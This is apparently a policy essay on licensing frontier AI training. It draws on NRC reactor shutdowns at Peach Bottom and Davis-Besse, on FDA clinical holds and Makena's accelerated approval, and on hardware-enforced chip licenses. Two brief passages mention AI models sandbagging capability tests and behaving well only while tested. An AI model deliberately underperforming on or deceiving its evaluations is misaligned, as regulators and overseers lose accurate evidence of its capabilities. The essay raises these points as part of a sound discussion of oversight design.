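On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping in the control room. On March 31, the agency ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and not to restart Unit 2, which was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, especially on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift, and shift supervisors and the managers above them either knew or should have known.

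The NRC ordered the shutdown because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, although no equipment had failed. It could reach that conclusion without calculating the chance of an accident.

The NRC had tried lighter measures before ordering the shutdown. In June 1985, an inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep. A year later, the agency proposed a fine for a series of operator errors and wrote to the company's chairman about them. LegiStorm's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a summary of a report to Congress, lists eight notices of violation and $485,000 in civil penalties between 1970 and 1987.

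Under the order, the company had to get a detailed plan approved before it could propose a restart. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes the negotiations. In its first plan, in August 1987, the company blamed poor plant leadership, slow training of replacement operators and an outdated culture, among other things. NRC staff objected that the plan didn't address the company's inability to find and fix its own problems, and they suspended their review until the company submitted a better one. The company reorganized its nuclear division that fall. Its chairman and president retired in March 1988, and the staff accepted a revised plan in October.

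The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Unit 2 stayed shut until May 22 and Unit 3 until December 11, more than two and a half years after the order. The shutdown cost the company $58 million in 1987 alone, about 120 times the penalties it had paid since 1970.

The NRC also considered revoking the licenses of the operators who had slept or been inattentive at the reactor's controls. It decided against this because they had been candid, retraining seemed to have worked, managers bore much of the blame and the plant needed experienced people. It fined most of them instead.

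In 1987 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had no guidelines for owners on when problems were bad enough for a shutdown, and that the commissioners couldn't agree on the specifics. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) recommended criteria for restarting a plant, including an approved repair plan, inspections, independent review of the NRC's actions and public participation. The NRC adopted restart guidelines in March 1990, but it still had no specific guidance on ordering a shutdown when it needed some for Davis-Besse.

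### Davis-Besse, 2001 and 2002

Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid of a reactor like Davis-Besse's. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could snap off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the refueling planned for the end of March.

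The license already prohibited leaks through this part of the reactor. NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking, since all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, but nobody had seen a leak there. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC believed it needed more direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for violating the license, and it could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down.

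The plant's leak measurements couldn't settle the question either. The license allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later estimated the leak behind the worst corrosion at only 0.025 gallons a minute. A limit that is supposed to shut a plant automatically doesn't help if operators can't tell when they have crossed it.

The staff therefore drafted an order based instead on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance on shutdowns, so they borrowed five safety principles from the NRC's guidance on license amendments. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them, in part because the required inspections were too weak to show whether safety margins were adequate. The draft order went to the commissioners on November 21.

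At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing," and the operator turned out to have other duties.

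The NRC also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year of a nozzle failure that caused a serious loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that this would damage the reactor core. Together, these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC put the added risk from seven more weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000. GAO's consultants objected that the estimate left out corrosion and included no analysis of its uncertainty. GAO also said the risk exceeded what the agency generally accepted, a claim that NRC (2004) called "not factually correct."

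After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found the cavity beneath it. The lid is 6 inches thick, but at the cavity only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The reactor stayed shut until March 2004, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, a record at the time.

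The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money, and that it had informally begun to require "absolute proof" before it would shut a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners. He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out running the reactor until February. The cracks were about as large as the staff had predicted, and nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion. He also insisted that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date.

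The staff disagreed about whether to issue the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long told the commissioners that he was one of three reviewers who had "voted" to issue it. GAO couldn't find records that would establish the motive for the decision, and the NRC didn't give FirstEnergy a written assessment until a year afterward.

Meserve was right that hindsight makes the decision look worse. The staff correctly answered the question they had asked about cracks. But the reason for opening the reactor was that nobody knew its condition, and an inspection in December would probably have found the cavity seven weeks earlier. The NRC was also relying on the owner for much of its information, and a federal jury later convicted a former Davis-Besse employee of submitting false statements to the agency.

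Peach Bottom was an easier case than Davis-Besse, where the NRC had to argue about the probability of a problem it couldn't see, because sleeping on duty was itself a violation and witnesses could confirm it within days.

### How often the NRC stops a reactor

In 2004 GAO reported that the NRC had closed a working power plant by enforcement order only once, at Peach Bottom, since its founding 28 years earlier. Revoking an operating reactor's license would also have required such an order, so by that count the NRC had never revoked one. Lochbaum wrote in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* (2016) that the agency still hadn't declared a reactor unsafe since Peach Bottom.

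Lochbaum also describes an earlier case that GAO's count leaves out. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of a defect in the computer code used to check whether their pipes could survive an earthquake. GAO may have excluded these orders because they corrected a design analysis rather than punishing misconduct.

The NRC does revoke the licenses of smaller companies that use radioactive material. EFMR (2023), a nuclear monitoring group, reposted a notice in which the NRC revoked the license of one such company, APINDE, for failing to act. The company had 30 days to show why it should keep its license.

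Refusing to let a reactor restart seems much easier than ordering it to stop. Lochbaum counts 52 outages of a year or more at US reactors, and during many of them the NRC gave the owner a list of repairs to finish before restarting. The list for Davis-Besse had 29 items. He once asked the agency whether several plants with such lists had been safe just before they shut down. It replied that multiple layers of protection had kept them safe, but that they still had to fix the problems before restarting.

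Lochbaum considers this absurd. The agency's position is at least coherent, since a plant can have a thinner safety margin than it should and still be fairly safe. But it means that defects serious enough to prevent a reactor from restarting might not be enough to shut it down, so much depends on whether the reactor is running when the regulator decides.

### Can a sanction deter if nobody uses it?

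Revoking a license harms many people who have done nothing wrong, such as employees and customers. It is also likely to start a long court fight, and it is too severe for most violations. A regulator that can choose only between a small fine and destroying the company will usually choose the fine, and a company that knows this may not take the threat of revocation seriously.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging sanctions in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension, with license revocation at the top. The regulator rarely has to revoke a license, because a company that resists at one level can expect a worse sanction at the next.

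The earlier test for a binding condition, p × F + q × L > C, shows why the middle of the pyramid matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer facing a $300 million cost for a three-month testing stop would lose $50 billion if its license were revoked. If it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the regulator would revoke the license over one skipped test, the expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the cost of the stop, so it skips the test.

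Suspension works differently if the regulator can halt training for long enough to cost the developer $1 billion. A developer that sees a 40 percent chance of suspension for skipping the test has an expected loss of $400 million, so it stops for the test. It could still defy a suspension, but that would give the regulator a much stronger reason to revoke its license. If the chance of revocation were then 1 in 5, defiance would have an expected cost of $10 billion. The threat of revocation therefore makes suspension credible, even if no regulator ever revokes a license.

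The reactor cases give this theory some support. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy moved its shutdown six weeks earlier the day after it heard an order was with the commissioners. At Peach Bottom, though, 17 years of notices and small fines didn't stop operators from sleeping on duty, and the managers may never have expected the NRC to go further. The sanctions at the lower levels of a pyramid have to be severe enough to get a company's attention, and the company has to believe the regulator will escalate.

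### What revocation would mean for an AI developer

A reactor license covers a particular plant. The effect of revoking an AI license would depend on what the license covered, and the law would have to say what happens to the rest of the business.

| License revoked | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Development license | New runs, and further training of existing models | Sales and internal use of finished models |
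| Deployment license | Service to customers | Training and internal use |
| Data center license | Covered work at that site | Work at other licensed sites |

The hardest part of revoking an AI license is dealing with existing weights. When a reactor closes for good, its fuel is still dangerous, and the owner remains responsible for it. Weights also remain dangerous after training ends, and they are much easier to copy. A revocation order could require the developer to delete them, store them securely or hand them to a custodian, but it couldn't recall weights the developer had already published. If the developer's security duties existed only as license conditions, revocation could end those duties while the weights were still on its servers, so the law would need to keep the duties in force after revocation.

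A regulator would also have reason to hesitate because customers, such as a hospital or software company, might have built their systems around a model and need months to switch. Revoking only the development license would avoid this disruption, although an old model that no longer gets security fixes could become a problem.

The small number of frontier developers would also make the decision harder. The NRC oversaw 104 reactors in 2004, so each was about 1 percent of the total. Closing one of a few frontier developers would remove a much larger share of the industry and might send its customers to a rival with worse safety practices. The government may also be one of those customers.

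A suspension limited to training avoids much of this harm. Current customers would keep their service, and the developer would have a way to resume training, just as the Peach Bottom order left the plant's owner a way to restart. The regulator should publish its restart criteria in advance. It should also be able to act on conduct, such as staff routinely ignoring alerts from a monitoring system, because conduct is easier to prove than danger. Emergency orders, like those in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, could face the Davis-Besse problem if officials had to show that a model was dangerous before they could make the developer stop and test it.

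### Licenses that expire

Another way around that problem is to make the license short. A developer might get permission to train for three months at a time, and would have to stop training unless the regulator renewed it. An unsure official could then stop the run by doing nothing. Reactor licenses expire too, but they initially last 40 years, and the NRC has been granting 20-year extensions.

If Davis-Besse's license had run out on December 31, 2001, the NRC would have had to find the reactor safe enough to renew the license, and FirstEnergy would have had to supply the evidence. The staff might still have agreed, as they did to the February date, but they would have found it easier to refuse.

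Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, when the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license generally stays in force until the agency decides. A developer that applied on time could therefore continue a training run past the license's expiry date until the regulator decided. Congress would have to write an exception to this rule into any AI licensing law that relied on expiry to stop a run.

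Even with an exception, a developer could break the law and keep training. Some researchers want to build the license's expiry date into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could block certain computations, such as those above a compute threshold, when there is no current license.

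The license would be a short digital file. A regulator could list the chips, the size of the permitted job and the expiry date in it, then sign it with a secret cryptographic key. The guarantee processor would check the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. If the developer changed the date, the check would fail. When the license expired, the chips would stop running the job even if no inspector had noticed anything, so q in the inequality would be close to 1.

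Petrie and colleagues also describe a broader version, in which the processor blocks all use of the chip unless it receives a firmware update about every three months. That would keep security fixes and rules up to date, but a missed update could cut off customers as well as stop training. A license required only for large training jobs would suit a suspension better, provided the processor can tell those jobs from ordinary use. A developer might try to disguise a large job by splitting it into many small ones, which is one reason the enclosures would need to share information.

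The hardware isn't ready. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect that early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Chips already in data centers don't have the enclosure, so a developer with enough of them could train without a license for years. The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't set back, unless the license permits a fixed number of operations instead.

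When a chip checks for a valid license, it confirms only that a regulator approved the run. The proposal also includes chips that would test a model during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. But developers might train a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues say preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

Another serious objection is that letting licenses lapse could give too much power to whoever controls renewals. Under the NRC's rules, an owner facing an order learns the allegations and can demand a hearing, and the staff have to defend their evidence. A regulator that let a license lapse might never have to give a reason. It could punish a company for its politics, or do the same damage by accident during a budget crisis or staff shortage. A thief who stole the signing key could approve illegal runs, and anyone who could block renewals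 could stop lawful ones across the country.

The law could reduce some of these risks by requiring written reasons for any refusal and a hearing within days, and the regulator could renew each license a month early so that a short delay wouldn't force anyone to stop. But officials may be more likely to approve renewals too easily. If each stop costs a developer millions of dollars a day and renewals come up every three months, officials will be under pressure to approve them all, and renewal could become mere paperwork.

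Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could require approval from several countries before a large training run. That would make it harder for one government to license its own favorites, but, depending on the voting rule, it could also let a rival government stop a run by withholding approval.

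## What FDA conditions stopped and what they only requested

The FDA avoids the problem that held up the NRC at Davis-Besse because it can stop a drug trial when the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk, without showing that the drug is dangerous. Its drug center alone imposed 380 such stops in fiscal year 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. But the FDA also approved a drug in 2011 on the understanding that its maker would run another trial. That trial failed in 2019, and the FDA didn't get the drug off the market until 2023. The agency wanted evidence from a company in both situations, but it was much more effective when the company still needed its permission.

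### The clinical hold

A US company that wants to test an unapproved drug in people files an investigational new drug application, which contains animal results, manufacturing data and a plan for the trial. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the drug is exempt from the usual approval requirement once the application is in effect, so the company can lawfully ship it to hospitals for the trial. The company has to wait 30 days after filing, and the trial may then begin if the FDA doesn't object.

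The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds. In Phase 1, when a drug is usually new to humans and the trials are small, the agency can impose a hold if:

- participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the researchers aren't qualified;
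- the brochure that tells researchers about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks;
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes patients only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

In the larger trials of Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also object that the trial's design clearly won't meet its own objectives.

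An FDA reviewer who lacks evidence can impose a hold for that reason, and the company then has to get the evidence. The NRC would have found this ground for a hold very useful at Davis-Besse.

If a trial hasn't started, a hold means nobody receives the drug. In an ongoing trial, the company can't give the drug to new participants, and existing ones normally stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can also cover only part of a trial. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. It can order a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. To get the hold lifted, the company must address every deficiency, and the FDA then has 30 days to review the response. The company can't resume the trial until the FDA says it can.

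The consequences of official silence therefore change partway through. During the first 30 days, silence leads to the trial starting, but once there is a hold, silence keeps the trial stopped. An overworked agency might let a bad trial begin by mistake, and this is a live concern. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) mentions worries about a cut of roughly 20 percent in the FDA's workforce. (Congress created the foundation to support the FDA. The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the meeting behind the report.)

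### How often holds happen, and why

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. Reviewers cited problems with the clinical plan in 67 cases, product quality in 60 and animal studies in 39, often giving more than one reason. The agency lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year, after a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341. Including those, the FDA cleared about 96 percent of the applications within a year.

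The low number of holds understates the FDA's influence, because companies spend a long time preparing to avoid one. The safety studies needed for an application typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. According to older FDA guidance, discussion resolves most potential holds before the agency issues an order, especially those about poor patient monitoring. If a company rewrites its trial plan after such a discussion, the change doesn't appear in the count of holds, much as Millstone's last-minute repairs didn't appear in counts of reactor shutdowns.

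Of the 2013 holds, 67 involved clinical problems. In 62 of those, the FDA objected to missing safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving the drug or a system for recording bad reactions, rather than to harm already seen in people. A company could fix many of these problems by editing its plan, but the edits committed it to treating participants differently.

The most common quality problem, found in 22 of the 60 cases, was a missing certificate of analysis, a record of laboratory tests on the drug or its active ingredient. Some companies may have only needed to attach a certificate they had forgotten, which is paperwork, but a company that hadn't done the tests would have had to do them. A license can make good use of documents that are hard to produce honestly without doing the work they record.

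Fear of a hold also leads companies to submit useless paperwork. Participants at the foundation's meeting said that companies submit everything they can think of because they don't know what reviewers want, and that reviewers rarely tell them to send less. Small companies are especially cautious because they need early trial results to raise money.

The hold rate also depends on the reviewers. At the FDA's center for biological products, which include vaccines and cell therapies, it fell from 26 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4 percent as of the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. An FDA official credited changes in the center's own practices and earlier communication with companies. The products probably didn't become three times safer in three years. Either the center had been stopping trials over problems that earlier communication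 could have solved, or it had started to let more problems through, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### What a hold costs

In *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022) searched company announcements from 2016 to 2021 and found 39 holds on cancer drugs, including 29 for toxicity and 7 for manufacturing problems. The toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve and the manufacturing holds 108. Companies resolved all seven manufacturing holds but only 18 of the toxicity holds. Of the other 11 toxicity holds, six ended in termination and five were still in force.

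When a small or medium-sized company announced a toxicity hold, its share price fell by a median of 15 percent, compared with zero for large companies. In the inequality p × F + q × L > C, a hold makes L very large for a company with one promising drug, so the company has a strong reason to comply even without a fine. The search missed unannounced holds and companies that had since disappeared, so it probably understates the damage a hold can do to a small firm.

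A hold can change how a trial is run and still fail to prevent more deaths. In 2016 Juno Therapeutics was testing JCAR015, a cancer treatment made from re-engineered immune cells. Three of 20 patients died, and the FDA put the trial on hold on July 7. The suspected cause was fludarabine, a drug that patients received to prepare their bodies for the treatment. The FDA lifted the hold on July 12, and the trial continued without fludarabine. Two more patients then died, and a second hold followed in November.

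Juno dropped JCAR015 and turned to JCAR017, which attacked the same target on cancer cells but differed in several parts of its design and in how the company selected the cells used to make it. The FDA eventually approved JCAR017 for lymphoma. Juno's market value had fallen by $1.36 billion after the first announcement and $1.39 billion after the second, though Snyder and colleagues note that the share price also moved a lot at other times.

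The second hold helped push Juno toward a different product, which makes it about as binding as a condition can be. The first hold stopped the trial for five days, which was long enough to hear a plausible theory about the deaths but not to test it. The theory turned out to be wrong or at least incomplete. A developer whose training run had just produced an alarming result would also have a plausible theory within days and would strongly want to resume.

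### Trials that move abroad

Companies can avoid FDA review, at least for a while, by running their first trials abroad. In Australia, a company can notify the national regulator of a trial without the regulator assessing any data. An ethics committee reviews the science instead. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that Phase 1 cancer trials started there rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, most of them sponsored by young North American companies. Companies told the foundation that the reputational damage from an FDA hold was a meaningful factor in deciding whether to start abroad.

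Those companies would like lighter rules, so it makes sense to discount what they say about their motives a little. Australia also attracts them because trials there are faster and cost less. But the growth in trials is real and should be counted in C, the cost of the cheapest lawful plan. A hold constrains a company less when it can get its early data in Sydney, although the company still needs FDA approval to sell the drug to Americans.

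The FDA is responding to this competition. In September 2026 it opened a pilot program in which companies work with research institutions and submit parts of an application for review as they finish them. FDA (2026) presents the program as a way to find problems sooner and reduce the risk of a hold during the 30-day review, and it names China and Australia as places where first trials go faster. Reviewers can look at evidence earlier without demanding less of it, but the pressure to compete could still lower their standards. A regulator of AI training would face much the same pressure.

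### Approval in exchange for a promise

The FDA normally requires proof that a drug helps patients before approving it. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for some treatments for serious diseases. Under this pathway, the company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be tumor shrinkage rather than longer survival. The FDA can require a confirmatory trial afterward to check whether the benefit is real, and it can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

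There is a strong case for letting companies sell a drug before they finish testing whether it improves survival, because those trials can take many years and some patients would die waiting for a drug that works. But companies may not finish the trials once they are already selling the drug.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug center granted through 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four applications had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

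These numbers aren't as bad as the headlines suggested. The 35 overdue cases were about 13 percent of all approvals, and many of the other unfinished trials were probably for recently approved drugs. Some delays also had legitimate causes. Medical Economics mentions changes in the standard treatment for a disease, which can make a trial design obsolete, and changes in the drug's ownership.

A trial counts as late only if it misses a deadline that the company negotiated. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, the Harvard drug researcher Jerry Avorn complained that the FDA had given Biogen nine years to finish its trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. That trial could not have counted as late before 2030. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial before it produced the promised answer.

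### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval because a small trial had found fewer early births among women who took it. The company had to run a larger trial to find out whether the babies were healthier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial finds no benefit |
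| October 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawing the approval |
| October 2022 | The FDA holds a public hearing |
| March 2023 | Covis, by then the owner, announces that it is withdrawing the drug voluntarily |
| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval, effective immediately |

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women. Among those who took Makena, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those who took a placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The babies did no better. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled mostly lower-risk women outside the United States and that the drug might still help American women at higher risk. The argument had some basis, but Covis was asking the FDA to leave a drug on sale because nobody had ruled out that it worked. Makena could also cause blood clots and depression (Fortune, 2023).

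The hearing and appeal took nearly three years, according to JD Supra, and Covis could sell Makena throughout. Under a clinical hold, by contrast, the trial stays stopped while the company and the FDA argue. Fortune reports that Makena was the first drug with this kind of early approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. In earlier cases, the companies gave in once the agency made its intentions clear.

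Some of that reluctance may have been a choice. HHS OIG found that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13 percent of all accelerated approvals since 1992, and that half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021. The law hadn't changed yet, but scrutiny of the program had increased.

### Why the promise was weak

The approval changes what a delay is worth to the company. Suppose a drug would earn $400 million a year until its patent expires on a fixed date, and its maker sees an even chance that the confirmatory trial will fail. (The numbers are invented.)

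When the FDA requires a trial result before approving a drug, each year of delay loses the company a year of sales if the drug works. With a 50% chance that it works and annual sales of $400 million, the expected loss is $200 million a year, so the company hurries. If the FDA has already approved the drug, a delay lets the company keep selling a drug that may not work. The expected gain is also $200 million a year, which gives the company a reason to put off the same trial.

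This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, since a manager whose trial is enrolling slowly has less reason to open more sites. Approval also makes enrollment harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo. This is partly why Makena's trial had to recruit mostly abroad.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to finish a trial, such as persuading doubtful doctors and insurers, and most companies do finish eventually. It also assumes that the FDA won't act against a late trial, which was close to the truth. In 2022, Senator Ron Wyden complained to the FDA's commissioner that the agency had "shied away from using its authority" to make companies meet their obligations (Michigan Public, 2022).

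### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. By the date of approval, the FDA must also set the trial's conditions, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the act made it illegal to fail to pursue the trial diligently. It also replaced the kind of hearing Covis had used with a faster procedure, although companies can still meet with the commissioner's office and appeal in writing.

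The requirement to have a trial under way makes a company carry out part of its promise before approval. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said that it would generally consider a trial under way if it had a target completion date, the company had a credible plan for meeting that date, and enrollment had begun. A contract with a research firm and a written protocol wouldn't be enough.

The agency had already shown that it would refuse drugs on this ground. In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that the FDA had turned down odronextamab, a treatment for two kinds of lymphoma. Regeneron said that the only obstacle was enrollment in its confirmatory trials. Patients had joined the dose-finding part of the trials, but the FDA wanted the confirmatory part to be under way. Regeneron then enrolled enough patients to meet the agency's target for one of the two diseases and resubmitted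 that application, which the FDA accepted for review in early 2025. A letter about an overdue trial would be very unlikely to have the same effect on a drug already on sale.

The FDA favored earlier confirmatory trials before it could require them. In CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*, FDA cancer officials recommended that companies begin confirming a drug's benefit before approval. Some companies presumably followed that advice, and the new power changed little for them.

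There is still little evidence on the reform as a whole. In a January 2025 follow-up report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the HHS inspector general raised concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs reviewed. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the conclusion that the confirmatory trial, the FDA's main protection against a bad early approval, "has been limited in execution." The inspector general also wanted clearer guidelines on when the FDA's accelerated approval council should give input, but the FDA agreed only to improve its documentation.

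That report mostly reflects practice under the old rules. Even at the end of 2026 it's early to say whether trials finish sooner, since a confirmatory trial that began in 2023 might easily need another few years. The reform also lets the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval but doesn't oblige it to, and once the drug is approved, the company again has a reason to go slowly. Having patients enrolled makes the trial harder to abandon but doesn't ensure that it finishes on time.

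### Planned changes to AI medical devices

The same law also addressed when device makers need permission for changes. A medical device maker ordinarily needs new FDA permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This seldom causes trouble for a hip implant, but the maker of software that reads X-rays might want to retrain its model every few months as new images come in. Because a new submission each time would take longer than the retraining, many makers froze their models.

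Under the 2022 law the FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan says which future changes the maker may introduce without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, calls for three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
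- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the maker will collect and separate data, retrain the model, test it against fixed performance criteria, and deliver the update to users.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

In a hypothetical example, a device finds 93 percent of collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from two new scanners if the new version finds at least 93 percent in a set of 2,000 images not used for training, and false alarms don't increase. If the retrained model finds 95 percent, the maker can release it and record the results in its own files. If it finds 91 percent, the maker has to keep the old version in use. The plan doesn't cover detecting tumors, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA to add that.

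An early case is Caption Guidance, AI software that coaches nurses and other non-specialists through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before the law existed. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

The rules suggest that these plans have mainly made retraining easier, not restricted it. A plan is voluntary, and a maker without one can still ask permission for each significant change. Compared with the old rules, a plan removes the delay of asking each time in exchange for some added discipline. Its criteria stop a maker from releasing a retrained model that performs worse, but the maker couldn't have freely released that model before either.

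Direct evidence would be a count of the retrained models that failed their own criteria and were not released. Manufacturers keep those results in internal records, which the FDA sees mainly during inspections. The public summaries of authorized devices often describe the allowed changes but not what happened afterward. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a plan has blocked any bad updates.

The plan has a more basic limit as a template for frontier AI, because it controls which version of a model reaches patients but doesn't control training. A device maker can retrain its model on its own computers as often as it likes without breaking any rule. This is reasonable for X-ray software, which can't hurt anyone until a hospital uses it. It would be a poor fit for a model that could be stolen or used by staff before its release.

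### Measuring danger in drugs and in models

Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make the FDA's system workable, and one is that reviewers largely know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage and estimate how likely it is. Reviewers can also use ordinary statistics. If a drug caused liver failure in 0.3 percent of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among 1,000 patients would be (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5 percent. So if 1,000 patients take the drug and none has liver failure, reviewers can be fairly confident that the rate in similar patients is below 0.3 percent.

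The same arithmetic works for an AI model that passes 1,000 tests, but it supports a weaker conclusion because it assumes that the tests resemble later use. People will use a general-purpose model for things no tester thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also raise the possibility that training teaches a model to behave well during tests and differently afterward, whereas a liver's response to a drug doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a clinical trial.

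AI developers may also have to rule out rarer failures. A model that performs 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day at a failure rate of one in a million. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A developer could run that many on a saved checkpoint without endangering anyone, whereas no company could give a drug to 3 million trial participants. But more computing power wouldn't assure the developer that the tests were the right ones.

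Carpenter and Ezell describe some AI risks as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Other risks may be harms that nobody has imagined yet. A regulator therefore couldn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and check whether a model was below it, as a drug reviewer might do with liver failure.

This is a strong argument against copying the FDA's final approval decision, in which reviewers weigh a measured benefit against a measured risk, but a weaker one against copying the clinical hold. Most holds in 2013 rested on whether the company had done the expected tests, whether the product was what the company said it was, and whether someone would notice and stop if things went wrong, rather than on a calculation of how many participants would be hurt. Regulators could ask similar questions about training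 without solving the science of AI risk first.

Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed, because the company already had its approval. The delay happened even though premature birth is easy to define and count, and the trial was large and its result was clear. Regulators would probably take longer to act on a disputed AI evaluation under the same arrangement.

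### A hold for training runs

A training license could borrow the 30-day wait. A developer would file a plan for each large run and could start after 30 days unless the regulator imposed a hold. The grounds might follow the FDA's Phase 1 list fairly closely:

| FDA ground for a hold | A possible version for training |
|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk to participants | Tests of the starting checkpoint found a dangerous ability that the planned safeguards don't cover |
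| Unqualified researchers | Nobody with the right expertise has the authority to halt the run |
| Misleading or incomplete brochure | The plan leaves out known incidents from earlier runs |
| Too little information to assess risk | The developer hasn't tested the starting checkpoint or described the new training tasks |

Only the top row requires the regulator to judge how dangerous the model is, and even there the developer's own tests would supply much of the evidence. The bottom row would have the most effect, and it would also give developers a reason to test early, since a missing test could delay them by months. A pretraining run that starts from random weights has no checkpoint to test, so the regulator would have to rely on the plan and on tests of the developer's previous model.

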